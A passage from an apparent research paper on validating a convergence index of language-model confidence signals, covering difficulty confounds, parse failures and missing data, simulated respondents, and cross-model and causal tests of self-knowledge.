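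Reply length especially confounds the hedging channel, even if a researcher leaves out the length measure that Wang includes there. If a model used one hedge per 100 words regardless of its confidence, a 500-word solution would contain five hedges and a 100-word answer only one. Long calculations also give a model reason to call a calculator. The hedging and tool channels could therefore agree because both reflect how many steps a problem has, even if neither contains any information about which problems the model will get wrong.

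Counting hedges per 100 words removes this effect, but length can also be informative. Moran and Whiting trained a simple classifier on features of the question and of a model's explanation of its yes/no judgement. Wrong answers tended to have longer explanations, most clearly in mathematics. On LegalBench, the classifier reached an AUROC of 0.788, compared with 0.662 for the question features alone. Controlling for length might therefore remove some of the model's own signal as well as an artefact, so it makes sense to report the index with and without the control. Scoring can also create agreement, if the program records failed replies as zero in several channels.

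### Is judging difficulty a form of self-knowledge?

Researchers who study animals have had a similar dispute. In a typical experiment, a monkey can take a memory test for a large reward or decline the test for a small, guaranteed one, and it declines more often when the test is hard. Hampton (2009), in *Multiple Demonstrations of Metacognition in Nonhumans*, distinguished several possible explanations. The monkey may have learned that it tends to fail with certain stimuli or after long delays, cues that an observer could use too. It may react to its own behaviour, such as hesitating, or the urge to decline may compete with a weak urge to answer. Its choice would be evidence of introspection only if it used private information, such as the strength of its memory.

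Similar results from several experiments therefore need not support introspection, because each result may have one of the other explanations. Agreement between channels need not support it either, for the same reason. Visible difficulty corresponds to the cues an observer could use, and the length of a model's reasoning is closer to an animal's hesitation.

Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) argue in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* that judging difficulty can make a model's reports more reliable without showing that the model has access to its own knowledge. To reduce the role of familiar cues, they taught models invented facts, then trained them to report what they knew on ordinary trivia questions. They report that the second training also improved the models' judgements about the invented facts. Other models have had no chance to learn these facts, so general difficulty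 should be a poorer guide to whether a model knows them, although some may still look easier to remember than others.

Correcting for overall performance is not enough to meet this standard. Wang, Wu and colleagues argue in *Decoupling Metacognition from Cognition* that calibration scores make a model's metacognition look better on easy tasks and worse on hard ones, and they propose a measure that separates the two abilities. Park and colleagues use *d*′, a signal detection measure that corrects for a general tendency to say yes. A model could still do well on either measure by saying yes to easy-looking questions and no to hard-looking ones, because the difficulty of individual questions would remain a useful cue.

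The opposite view is that judging difficulty well is a useful skill and may be part of self-knowledge. People also rely on cues about difficulty when they decide whether they know something, so excluding these cues would mean denying self-knowledge to people in many ordinary cases. If self-knowledge is the ability to tell which questions one will answer correctly, the information can come from any source. A model that declines hard questions and gets most of the others right has this ability to some degree.

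A model can also know that a question is hard without knowing that it is too hard for the model itself. A weak model and a strong one could rank the same questions by difficulty in the same order, but the weak one should decline more of them. Moran and Whiting's finding that average confidence poorly predicts average accuracy suggests that models often fail to adjust for their own ability. A convergence index cannot detect this failure, because rank correlations ignore the threshold at which each model declines to answer.

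On the broad view, a high index may reflect self-knowledge even if difficulty explains all of the agreement, provided that the channels also separate right answers from wrong ones. That might satisfy a user who only wants to filter out errors, but another model's confidence or a classifier trained on the questions could do this equally well, and all of these methods would probably work less well on unfamiliar topics. On the strict view, only the agreement that remains after a good control for difficulty counts. The published MCI values include no such control, so they cannot establish that any agreement remains.

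The choice between the views also matters in practice for a system that sends each question to one of several models. If two models are confident about exactly the same questions, their confidence can't be used to choose between them on any particular question. That choice depends on where one model will succeed and the other will fail, which shared difficulty doesn't predict.

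## What do parse failures and missing replies do to the index?

Failed replies can create agreement between channels or hide it, depending on which items they affect and how the scoring program records them. The program has to turn every reply into a confidence signal before a researcher can calculate an index, but some replies never arrive, and others are parse failures, from which the program cannot extract the required value.

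### From a reply to a signal

MIRROR's betting prompt asks for one line with the answer and another with the word BET and a number from 1 to 10. A program usually extracts this kind of number with a regular expression, a search pattern such as "BET:" followed by one or two digits. The invented replies in this table show how the search can go wrong.

| Problem | Example | What a simple program might record |
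|---|---|---|
| Wrong format | "I would stake nine points on this" | No bet |
| Truncation | A long solution reaches the length limit before the bet | No bet |
| Refusal | "I'd rather not gamble" | No bet |
| Server error | No text arrives | No bet, or no hedging phrases |
| Skip read as a failure | "I'll pass on this one" instead of SKIP | No decision |
| Skip read as an answer | "ANSWER: SKIP" | A wrong answer |
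| Misread number | "BET: 7 (out of 10)", if the program takes the last number | A bet of 10 |

A server error contains no information about the model's confidence, but a skip in the wrong words is a clear sign of doubt. A program that records both as "failed" loses this difference. The last two problems are harder to notice because the program still returns a value. The hedging channel has a similar problem because it has no required format. An empty reply contains no hedges, so it would count as the highest confidence.

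*Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) describes a misreading of this kind in a multilingual mathematics benchmark. The extraction program treated every full stop as a decimal point and dropped the zeros after it, so it would read the German "1.000" (one thousand) as 1.

Failure rates vary greatly across models and question sets. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that regular expressions failed to parse 94.1% of the MMLU replies from the smallest EuroLLM model but only 1.2% of those from the 9B version. For the 1B Llama 3 model, the rate was 3.6% on easy science questions and 36.4% on GPQA's graduate-level questions. If hard questions cause failures in several channels, the failures will tend to affect the same items.

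The choice of search pattern can affect a score more than the choice of model. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, one model scored 0.3% when the program required an exact match and 80.0% when only the beginning had to match. *EuroLLM-22B* (2026) found that regular expressions ranked Gemma 3 27B above Qwen3 32B on MMLU, while human judges and a language model both ranked it below.

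### Three kinds of missing data

Whether a researcher can safely ignore missing signals depends on why they are missing. Zeng, Adams and Bodenham (2025), in *Exact Bounds of Spearman's footrule in the Presence of Missing Data*, set out the three standard cases:

- Data are missing completely at random if the loss is unrelated to anything about the items or the signals. A brief server outage that interrupts requests in arbitrary order is an example.
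- Data are missing at random if the loss depends only on things the researcher has observed. For example, arithmetic replies may hit the length limit more often than others, but among arithmetic questions the loss has nothing to do with the size of the bet.
- Data are missing not at random if the loss depends on the missing value itself. A model might write a proper bet when it is sure and an evasive sentence when it isn't.

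The third case is plausible for confidence signals. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) attributes 47% of its parsing failures to replies with several contradictory answers. It treats the failures as genuine problems with the models and excludes them from its accuracy figures. Excluding them would be a poor choice in a study of confidence, because a model that gives two contradictory answers may well be unsure.

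Cacioli found that parsing failed on 18.8% of the trials that models got right and 10.1% of those they got wrong, so the failures are not completely random. This difference does not show whether the failures depend on the missing confidence values, because a researcher who knows which answers were right can adjust for correctness.

A study with several channels can partly check whether missing replies are related to the model's confidence. Suppose a model skips 10% of the questions for which it gave a readable bet, but 40% of those for which it didn't. The model was then probably less confident on the questions with missing bets. Even if the two rates are equal, whether a bet is missing may still depend on something specific to betting.

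### Coding failures as low confidence

Suppose that two channels are unrelated, that both fail on the same share *q* of items, and that the program records each failure as the lowest confidence. The failed items then tie for the bottom ranks in both channels. With ranks scaled to run from 0 to 1, the failed items have a rank of *q*/2 and the others have an average rank of (1 + *q*)/2. The difference between these is 1/2, so the covariance between the channels is *q*(1 − *q*)/4. The variance of the ranks in each channel is (1 − *q*³)/12. Dividing the covariance by the variance gives a Spearman correlation of

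3*q*(1 − *q*) / (1 − *q*³).

Before any correction for ties, the coefficient for these two channels is 3*q*(1 − *q*), where *q* is the share of items that fail. This is 0.27 if 10% of the items fail and 0.48 if 20% do. The same formula follows from theorems about data with many zeros, such as insurance claims, in *Rank-based concordance for zero-inflated data* (Arends, Lyu and colleagues, 2025). The coefficient's maximum is 1 − *q*³.

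Failures on different items have the opposite effect. If two channels have a true correlation of *r*, and each fails on a share *q* of the items independently of everything else, the correlation falls to

*r*(1 − *q*)⁴ / (1 − *q*³).

The table compares the two situations with a third, in which no item fails in both channels. Its values hold if failures are unrelated to the model's confidence and the valid signals have no ties.

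| True correlation | Share failing in each channel | Same items fail | Failures are independent | No item fails in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.27 | 0 | −0.03 |
| 0 | 20% | 0.48 | 0 | −0.12 |
| 0.5 | 10% | 0.64 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| 0.5 | 20% | 0.74 | 0.21 | 0.07 |

Yes/no channels can be even more sensitive to failures. Suppose two unrelated channels fail on the same 10% of items, and the model says yes to 90% of the remaining items in each. Recording the failures as no gives a correlation of 0.47. If the model says yes to only half of the remaining items, the correlation is 0.09. Failures therefore inflate the correlation most in channels where the model rarely expresses doubt, because they make up much of the variation there.

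If the program records shared failures as low confidence in one channel and high confidence in another, the correlation in the formula becomes negative. For example, it might score a server error as the lowest bet in one channel and as a reply without hedges in another. If an index has five unrelated channels and only the hedging channel records failures as high confidence, six of the ten correlations would be positive and four negative. A shared failure rate of 10% would then raise the index by 0.05 instead of 0.27.

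Recording failures as the middle of the scale isn't always neutral. If a model's valid bets are all 8 or higher, failures recorded as 5.5 are still the lowest values in the channel, and the result is the same as before.

Another option is to fill the gaps at random, as *ABCD* (2026) does for missing multiple-choice answers. Filling each gap with a randomly chosen valid signal from the same channel creates no agreement on average, but it adds noise. If failures are independent and affect 10% of items in each channel, a true correlation of 0.5 falls to about 0.41. At a failure rate of 25%, it falls to 0.28. A 25% rate is realistic for some models, since the main search pattern in *ABCD* succeeded on only 70–80% of the replies from two DeepSeek models, partly because of missing spaces.

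### Leaving out incomplete items

A program can instead drop every item that is missing a signal from at least one channel. This avoids false values but may leave few items. If each of five channels independently loses 5% of its replies, 77% of the items remain. If each loses 16%, 42% remain.

The remaining items may also not be representative of the full set. In the earlier example, two channels agreed only because both reflected how easy a question looks, and their correlation was 0.49. If failures remove the hardest fifth of the questions, and all the variables are normally distributed, the correlation among the rest is 0.36.

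Dropping items pair by pair keeps more data. With a 5% loss per channel, each correlation would use about 90% of the items. But the correlation between the bet and the opt-out might then be based on different questions from the correlation between the opt-out and hedging. The resulting matrix might be impossible to get from any complete data set, so the index can fall below its usual minimum of −0.25. Reporting the number of items behind each correlation would at least show how uneven the samples are.

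Zeng and colleagues show that ignoring incomplete pairs generally biases the estimate unless the data are missing completely at random. They also found cases where ignoring 5% to 10% of the data was risky, although some statisticians consider losses below 5% or 10% harmless.

Ghosh and colleagues' study illustrates how much item selection matters. It had 100 test questions for each of 30 combinations of model and question set, but the signals covered different parts of this grid.

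| Signal | Test questions with a value | Combinations covered |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1,166 | 12 |
| Probe | 2,400 | 24 |
| Consensus among samples | 2,451 | 29 |
| All three | 842 | 10 |

The untuned 7B model's stated confidence was excluded because it hardly varied, even though the program could read at least 99% of the model's replies in every format. Like failed replies, such exclusions affect which models and questions contribute to an index.

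On the 842 questions with all three signals, Ghosh and colleagues found a calibration error of 0.037 for stated confidence and 0.070 for consensus. When they used every available question, the errors were 0.036 and 0.043. The difference between the two signals therefore depended mostly on which questions the comparison included.

### How many replies did MIRROR lose?

Wang reports that parsing failed on 5.9% of replies overall, with rates from 0 to 16%, and on 4.96% in the experiment behind the MCI. Wang tested whether failures were related to model, channel, domain, question difficulty and reply length, and concluded that they were not completely random. Such tests cannot show whether failures also depended on the confidence values that were lost.

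MIRROR's data mark each parse failure, so a program could exclude these replies. The definition of the MCI doesn't specify whether Wang excluded them or gave them a value. The choice could matter even at these rates. If five unrelated channels without ties all failed on the same 4.96% of questions, recording the failures as the lowest confidence would give an index of 0.14, higher than six of the eight published values. About 14% of the questions would have to fail in every channel to produce DeepSeek-R1's 0.356. This is an extreme case, because different prompts probably fail on partly different questions, and the hedging channel may record failures as high confidence instead.

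Wang did examine how missing replies affect another result, the drop in confident failures when an outside program decides which parts of a task the model should hand over. In that experiment, 28% of the parts had no usable reply because of server errors, although the notes on the data set put the rate at 3–4% of records for the models Wang kept. The average drop was 72.9% with the missing replies left out and 55.5% with them counted as wrong. If a reply's chance of going missing depended moderately on what its result would have been, the drop could be anywhere from 12.3% to 77.8%. None of these calculations covers the MCI, so its sensitivity to missing replies is unknown.

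An audit of 420 automatic labels from six experiments gives some idea of how often MIRROR's programs misread replies. Wang counts 42 disagreements between the human and automatic labels, though the agreement rates imply 43, and attributes 40 of them to parsing. Of those 40 parsing errors, 35 came from an experiment on flawed questions, which does not affect the MCI.

The audit covered 50 labels from the experiment behind the MCI and found parsing errors in five. This suggests an error rate of 10%, but with so few labels the 95% interval runs from about 4% to 21%. Wang doesn't specify whether the auditor checked the bets and other confidence signals or only whether the program had marked the answers correctly.

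### Remedies and their costs

Server errors are the easiest to fix, because the researcher can send the request again. Raising the limit on reply length fixes most truncation but uses more computing. Repeating a prompt at temperature 0 rarely fixes a badly formatted reply.

Constrained decoding prevents format errors by blocking any word or symbol that would break a required structure, such as a JSON object with one field for the answer and another for the bet. Studies disagree about whether this lowers accuracy, but they don't all make the same comparison. *The Format Tax* (2026) found that asking for structured output reduced accuracy in most of its tests of open models, with or without constrained decoding. *Constrained Decoding* (2026) kept the prompt and expected format the same and found that enforcing the format matched or improved the results. Both findings fit the view that requesting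 a format, rather than enforcing it, is the main cause of lower accuracy.

The loss of accuracy from requiring a format also depends on the model. In *Capacity, Not Format* (2026), a request for JSON lowered the accuracy of Claude Haiku by 36 percentage points but left Claude Sonnet 4.6 at about 89%. Stronger models can lose accuracy too, as Claude Opus 4.7 did on competition mathematics, where it fell from 96.2% to 91.0%. A drop in one channel is itself a problem for an index, because channels with different accuracies cannot agree perfectly. MIRROR's hedging channel would have to remain free text, so its answers might differ from those in the constrained channels.

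A format constraint also forces a value from a model that would otherwise have refused or equivocated. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) warns of a "wrong answer, valid schema", and a bet could likewise be valid in form but uninformative, in which case it would no longer be counted as a failure. Letting the model reason freely and formatting its reply afterwards avoids much of the problem, and in *The Format Tax* this recovered most of the lost accuracy.

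A second parser can recover replies that the first failed to parse, without changing what the model writes. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) first applied a series of regular expressions and then asked GPT-4o mini to extract the answer letter. In *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026), 101 apparent failures by one DeepSeek model fell to eight after another language model reviewed most of them. Each reviewed reply requires an extra request, so for a full run of MIRROR's first experiment, reviewing only the 5% of replies that failed would take about 20,000 requests. This review would not catch replies that the first parser misread without reporting a failure.

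The second parser can also make mistakes, for example by inferring a bet from a confident tone. MedVision's *LLM-judge output parsing*, the documentation for a medical imaging benchmark, describes a safeguard in which the judge must quote the sentence that contains the value. A program then checks that the quotation appears in the original reply and reads the digits directly from it. For one Llama model, the second parser raised the share of readable replies on one kind of task from 14.5% to 97.9%.

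Hand audits can find silent misreadings, but they need many replies. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* checked 500 replies and found that its program extracted an answer from 98.7% of them, with false extractions in 0.9%. If an audit of 50 replies finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 6%. Checking 50 replies for each of MIRROR's 16 models on each of its five channels would mean reading 4,000 replies. Human readers also disagree, and the five people who labelled another 600 MIRROR items were unanimous on only 85.5% of them.

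Reweighting uses the remaining replies to represent the missing ones. If a program can read 80% of the replies to hard questions and all of the replies to easy ones, each remaining reply to a hard question counts 1.25 times. This corrects for differences in difficulty, but only if the missing replies to hard questions resemble the rest. It also becomes unstable when few replies are left. Under Cacioli's prompt with ten confidence labels, the program could read only 13.5% of one model's replies, so each would count more than seven times. In such cases, Cacioli's rule of excluding any combination of model and format with more than 30% parse failures is safer, though it reduces the number of models.

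A researcher can put bounds on the correlation without assuming anything about why data are missing. The lower bound comes from filling the gaps with the values that make the correlation as low as possible, and the upper bound from filling them with the values that make it as high as possible. Suppose a model bets high on half of a test's 200 items and low on the rest. Its opt-out decisions are missing for ten items, five with high bets and five with low ones. On the other 190, the bets and decisions match 114 times and differ 76 times, which gives a correlation of 0.20. The correlation would be 0.14 if the missing decisions all contradicted the bets and 0.24 if they all matched.

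The extremes are harder to find for graded signals. Zeng and colleagues provide efficient algorithms for Spearman's footrule, which adds up the absolute differences in rank, but not for the Spearman correlation used in the MCI. Their method also assumes no ties. In their simulation with 100 items and two unrelated variables, the range was about −0.2 to 0.4 when 30% of pairs were incomplete. A researcher could combine the bounds for all ten pairs of channels into a range for the index, but this range would be wider than necessary, because a value for a missing bet that raises one correlation may lower another.

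## How should a convergence index be validated?

A convergence index is useful only if it is high for models with self-knowledge and low for models without it. Leaving out one channel at a time, as Wang does, can show whether a ranking of models is stable but not what the channels measure. The seven tests below examine what the channels measure, and the result of each can count against the index. The researcher should decide what would count as failure before collecting the data.

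### Repeating each channel in different words

The researcher writes several versions of each prompt, asks the model every question in each version, and correlates the answers across versions within each channel. The mean of these correlations is the channel's reliability. If all five channels have a reliability of 0.3 and unrelated errors, the index cannot exceed 0.3 even for a model with perfect self-knowledge. Reliabilities this low count against the index, and so does a ranking of models that changes with the wording of the prompts.

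Repeating the same prompt is not enough to validate a convergence index. *The Metacognitive Probe* (Oliveira, 2026) gave eight models five tasks on confidence and error detection. Some models returned identical text in 40 repetitions, which gives a perfect retest correlation. Oliveira calls this code stability, not reliability across equivalent tests.

Changing the question format can affect results much more than repeating the questions. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, asked models about habits such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers. Some questions were statements to rate, and others were scenarios with four options. The models answered each of the 300 questions 30 times, and the five resulting scales all had a Cronbach's alpha of at least 0.93. But the two formats ranked the models in unrelated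 orders for the same habits (mean correlation −0.067).

Each reading also needs its own conversation. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared what 11 models reported about themselves with how they behaved in four tasks, across 54 combinations of temperature, random seed and system prompt. When the report and the task were in the same conversation, the correlation between them was 0.47 for sycophancy and 0.67 for honesty (measured through confidence calibration). In separate conversations, it fell to −0.07 for sycophancy but only to 0.53 for honesty. Only two of the 11 models kept a clearly positive correlation overall.

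The models' reports about sycophancy were fairly stable from one kind of conversation to the other (0.59), but their behaviour was not (−0.02). The earlier agreement therefore probably arose because the models could see their own reports. Specific questions about the behaviour in the task predicted it within one conversation, whereas a general personality questionnaire predicted almost nothing. This supports basing a convergence index on questions about each item rather than on a general question, such as how good the model is at history.

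### Simulated respondents

A researcher can calculate the index for artificial respondents whose knowledge is known exactly. Let D be how easy an item is for most models, and U whatever makes it easier or harder for one model in particular. Both have a variance of 1 and are unrelated. The model's own chance of success rises with

P = √0.5 × D + √0.5 × U,

and its answer is right when 0.8P + 0.6L is above zero, where L is luck that no respondent can foresee. Each channel reports 0.8 times the quantity that the respondent relies on, plus noise with a variance of 0.36. The respondents differ only in that quantity:

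- The self-knower relies on P.
- The difficulty judge relies on D.
- The cautious respondent relies on a habit, such as extra care with medical topics, that is unrelated to D and P.
- The random respondent produces only noise.
- The mixed respondent relies equally on D and on a cautious habit that no other model shares.

The table gives the expected results. For the swapped value, one channel in each pair comes from another model of the same type. The last column uses only items of average difficulty.

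| Respondent | Index | Index after controlling for difficulty | Swapped value | AUROC of one channel | AUROC at average difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-knower | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Difficulty judge | 0.64 | 0 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Cautious, habit shared by other models | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Random | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Mixed | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.65 | 0.50 |

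The plain index separates only the random respondent from the others. Controlling for difficulty reveals the difficulty judge, and swapping a channel reveals a habit that many models share. But the mixed respondent matches the self-knower in all three columns that need no answer key. Only the last column, which uses the answer key and holds difficulty constant, separates the self-knower from all the other respondents. An index without an answer key therefore fails this test, no matter how researchers adjust it for difficulty.

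Simulated respondents can also reveal faults in the prompts. For example, a simulated respondent might know its exact chance of answering each item correctly, with chances spread evenly from 0 to 1, and follow MIRROR's payoffs. It would call a tool on every item, so the five-channel MCI would be undefined even though the respondent is ideal. If its hedging fell steadily as its chances rose, the index for the other four channels would be about 0.92. The researcher should also run the simulated replies through the real scoring program, including some that the program cannot parse.

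*Free Energy Heuristics* (2026), a paper on decision-making under uncertainty, used this kind of check. It simulated agents with seven known settings of one parameter, gave them 200 tasks at each setting, and tried to recover the setting from three measures of behaviour. Calibration error failed, with a correlation of 0.036, so the validated estimator uses only the other two measures. The paper also warns that real language models may not behave like the simulated agents. Passing a simulation is therefore only a minimum requirement, though a failure is a serious problem because the simulated data meet all of the method's assumptions.

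### Taking one channel from another model

If model A's bets agree with model B's skips as well as they agree with A's own skips, the agreement contains no sign of anything specific to A. The cross-model excess measures this difference. For channels *c* and *d*, it is

ρ(A's *c*, A's *d*) − ρ(A's *c*, B's *d*),

averaged over all pairs of channels and several models B. This is a proposal that extends existing comparisons between models. An excess near zero would count against reading the index as a sign of self-knowledge.

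The researcher should average only the correlations that involve a swapped channel. Replacing one of five channels changes only four of the ten correlations. For the self-knower above, each of those four would fall to 0.32, but the full index would fall only from 0.64 to 0.51.

Differences in noise can create a false excess. Suppose both models judge only difficulty, but A's channels correlate with it at 0.8 and B's at 0.4. A's channels correlate with one another at 0.64 and with B's at 0.32, so A has the same excess as a real self-knower. A ratio avoids this:

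√(ρ(A's *c*, B's *d*) × ρ(B's *c*, A's *d*)) / √(ρ(A's *c*, A's *d*) × ρ(B's *c*, B's *d*)).

The ratio is 1 for these two models, since √(0.32 × 0.32) / √(0.64 × 0.16) = 1, and 0.5 for two self-knowers. It requires positive correlations and becomes unstable when they are small, so it would be little use for most models in MIRROR.

Blandfort and Pawar (2026) provide the closest existing evidence in *Strangers to Themselves*. They had 12 models, counting versions with and without reasoning separately, predict their own behaviour in nine evaluations, such as how often they would abandon a correct answer when a user objected. The models saw the exact test questions. Their predictions correlated only slightly more with their own behaviour (0.27) than with that of other models (0.25).

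A small excess means little if the models hardly differ. Blandfort and Pawar therefore estimate how much of a model's behaviour is specific to it:

1 − (*r* / *c*)²,

where *r* is the correlation between the model's behaviour and the average behaviour of the others, and *c* is the highest correlation that measurement noise allows. For accuracy across MMLU subjects, this share was about 0.04, because the models found mostly the same subjects hard. On one of the evaluations of AI agents it was about 0.97. Before interpreting a convergence index, a researcher should calculate the same share for success on the test items, and add items on which models differ if it is close to zero.

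Predictions of correctness provide weaker evidence for the same conclusion. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B to predict from the question alone whether Llama would answer it correctly. Llama's predictions were right 77.6% of the time and Qwen's 78.2%. But Llama gets about 78.3% of MMLU questions right, so always predicting success would have done as well. The comparison therefore had little chance of detecting self-knowledge in either model.

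There is also evidence of a real advantage. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) used models' explanations of their answers to predict the same models' behaviour. Replacing each explanation with one from a model of another family that had given the same answer made the predictions worse, even when the other model was stronger. An explanation concerns one answer, while Blandfort and Pawar's models had to predict rates over many situations. Bets and skips also concern single items, so their excess could be larger than 0.02.

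### Asking about another model's chances

Adding a second trait would turn the index into a full multitrait-multimethod matrix. The researcher could use the same channels to ask the model about its own success and about another model's success on the same items. For example, the model could bet on its own answer and then, in a new conversation, on whether the other model will be right.

In the simulation, suppose that 0.20 of each signal's variance comes from a quirk of the channel that affects questions about either model.

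| Correlation between | Respondent that knows both models' chances | Respondent that knows only difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Same model asked about, different channels | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Different models asked about, different channels | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| Different models asked about, same channel | 0.52 | 0.84 |

The result counts against the index if the top row does not exceed the middle one. A real model may know little about the other model and rely on general difficulty instead. For a respondent that knows its own chances, the middle value would then be 0.45, and the contrast would be smaller but still visible.

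A lower correlation between questions about different models does not prove self-knowledge, because changing the subject of a question may also change the answers for irrelevant reasons. Blandfort and Pawar compared questions about "you" with the same questions about capable AI agents in general. When models had only a description of the situation, they gave rates 0.15 lower for themselves than for agents in general on evaluations where a high rate was harmful. The two wordings also ranked items differently, but when models saw the exact test questions, the general wording predicted their behaviour about as well as the "you" wording (0.28 against 0.24). The researcher therefore needs the answer key again to check that the questions about each model best predict that model's success.

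The hedging and tool-call channels do not fit this design. A bet, a stated probability or a choice of task can be about another model, but a model hedges in its own answers, and a tool call helps only the model that makes it.

### Earlier matrices for language models

Previous multitrait-multimethod studies of language models mostly concern personality. In 2023, Serapio-García and co-authors applied the approach to two established personality questionnaires. Both ask the model to rate statements, so agreement between them is closer to reliability than to convergence between very different methods. Contreras also used two questionnaires, an established one and the new one about habits specific to language models, both with the same five-point format. The two questionnaires measure different traits, and no correlation between their scales remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

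Contreras's comparison with behaviour is more informative. The models wrote 2,500 replies to ordinary requests, and 151 people rated a sample of them. The models' descriptions of themselves correlated with these ratings at only 0.09 on average, although the ratings were reliable enough to allow correlations of 0.55 to 0.78. The highest correlation was 0.40, for wordiness. High internal reliability therefore did not guarantee that the questionnaire measured behaviour.

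The study also included ratings by other language models. On a scale for helpful, engaged replies, the models' self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with these ratings but at 0.18 with people's. The difference is based on 25 models and one uncorrected test (*p* = 0.042). Even so, it is a reason for caution when a language model scores the hedging channel, because the scorer and the model under test may share assumptions unrelated to correctness.

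The matrix in *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (Harry, Ngong and colleagues, 2026) describes people instead of models. The researchers estimated 26 psychological traits of Reddit users from their posts by two methods. One extracted features with word lists, and the other extracted them with GPT-4o. In both methods, GPT-4o then used the features to fill in questionnaires as if it were the user. The two methods' estimates of the same trait had a mean correlation of 0.06, about as low as the correlations between different traits.

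Harry and colleagues attribute the low values to differences in calibration. But shifting or stretching a scale doesn't change a correlation, so calibration differences of that kind can't explain them. They also report a mean correlation of 0.71 between the two 26-trait profiles of each post. But their printed formula uses scores before normalization, from questionnaires with different scales. If both methods give most people high scores for benevolence and low scores for gambling, every pair of profiles will correlate, even if the methods disagree about who is more benevolent. Correlating channels' averages across domains, as described earlier, carries the same risk.

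Other researchers have adapted the matrix to benchmarks. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compares how 56 benchmarks rank models, and checks whether benchmarks for the same concept agree more than those for different concepts. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) proposes using direct, reworded and translated prompts as the methods. These methods are more alike than a bet and hedged wording are, so this matrix would be a demanding test of reliability but a weak test of convergence. None of these studies uses the matrix for confidence signals about two models' chances, so that use remains untested.

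### Predicting right and wrong answers

If agreement between channels is informative, it should help predict which answers are right. The researcher chooses the best single channel on one half of the items, then tests on the other half whether using all the channels predicts correctness better than that channel combined with a measure of difficulty. If it does not, the index may still describe the model's consistency, but the extra channels add no information about its errors.

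Comparing items where the channels agree with items where they conflict can mislead. When three yes/no channels are unanimous, their average confidence is at its maximum or minimum, and extreme items are usually the easiest to predict. A fair test compares the unanimous items with an equal number of items that the best single channel scores highest or lowest.

Averaging repeated readings of one channel also reduces noise, so the index should be compared with a single channel that gets as many requests as all the index's channels together. For the simulated self-knower, one channel has an AUROC of 0.80 and the mean of five has 0.86. Five readings of the same channel would also reach 0.86 if all its noise were random, but only 0.83 if half of the noise variance came from a quirk that recurs in every reading. In the second case, using different channels would add 0.03.

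The difficulty measure should come from other models, because *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) defines difficulty relative to a population of solvers. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) measured an item's difficulty by the share of three other models that solved it. The paper estimated each model's confidence from its own past results, and this estimate had an AUROC 0.08 higher than stated confidence. When the paper compared only attempts at items with the same difficulty score, the lead fell to 0.05. The score had only four possible values, so items with the same score would still have differed somewhat in difficulty, and those differences may explain part of the remaining lead.

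Blandfort and Pawar used partial correlations to control for the average behaviour of other models. Models' predictions from a bare description of the situation added nothing detectable (0.04, interval −0.06 to 0.14), while predictions made with the exact questions added a little (0.12, interval 0.05 to 0.20). They warn that a positive result need not reflect self-knowledge, because a model's predictions may draw on something in the questions that the other models' average doesn't capture.

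A baseline that uses only the question helps with this problem. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) re-examined experiments in which models had to predict labels derived from their own activations. Simple classifiers that received only the model's initial encoding of the words matched or outperformed the models. When the researchers shuffled the labels used to define the target, so that the target no longer followed the meaning of the text, Llama 3.1 8B did hardly better than always choosing the more common label.

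A predictor trained on past results is a much stronger baseline. Xiao and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3 8B, on graded answers from eight models. Given a question, an answer and the name of the model that wrote the answer, Qwen3 8B predicted correctness on MMLU better than the models' own signals did.

| Signal | AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B | AUROC for Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| The model's P(True) | 0.807 | 0.707 |
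| The model's stated confidence | 0.805 | 0.738 |
| Qwen3 8B trained on eight models' results | 0.890 | 0.865 |

Researchers should test whether adding the channels to this predictor, which learned from thousands of marked answers, improves its predictions. The convergence index need not beat the predictor on its own. But if the channels don't improve the predictions, a user who already has such a predictor has no practical reason to measure them.

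### Changing what the model knows

The tests so far are correlational. A researcher can also teach a model new facts and see whether every channel responds. For example, fine-tuning could teach it half of a set of invented facts. On questions about those facts, its bets should rise, and it should skip less, hedge less and call fewer tools. Its confidence on the other half should stay the same. For each channel, the effect is

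(change on taught facts) − (change on untaught facts).

If accuracy has clearly risen but only one or two channels respond, the index combines signals with different causes. A third set of questions can control for familiarity. These questions appear in training without their answers, so the model's confidence on them should not rise.

In the experiment described earlier, Park and colleagues taught models invented facts to test a training method, not to compare five channels. Training also has side effects. When Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models on records of the models' own behaviour, the models became better at some narrow predictions, but their behaviour also changed, so their predictions partly described how they had behaved before training. The researcher therefore has to measure accuracy and every channel again after training. Supplying a fact in the prompt leaves the weights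 unchanged, but then the channels might agree only because the model can see the answer.

### Changing the model's internal confidence

If the channels share a cause, steering the model's activations toward high or low confidence should change all of them. The studies described earlier tested this mainly for abstention. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* built the steering direction from the model's output probabilities, not its stated confidence, and found that abstention changed as a common cause would predict.

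The researchers also analysed how steering changed abstention. They considered whether it moved probability from the option to abstain to the answers, or changed the rule that turns confidence into a decision. They concluded that the shift in probability was the main mechanism. But a model that gives the option to abstain less probability will nearly always choose it less often, so their conclusion nearly restates the result. Measuring bets or hedging under the same steering would be a stronger test, because those prompts contain no option to abstain.

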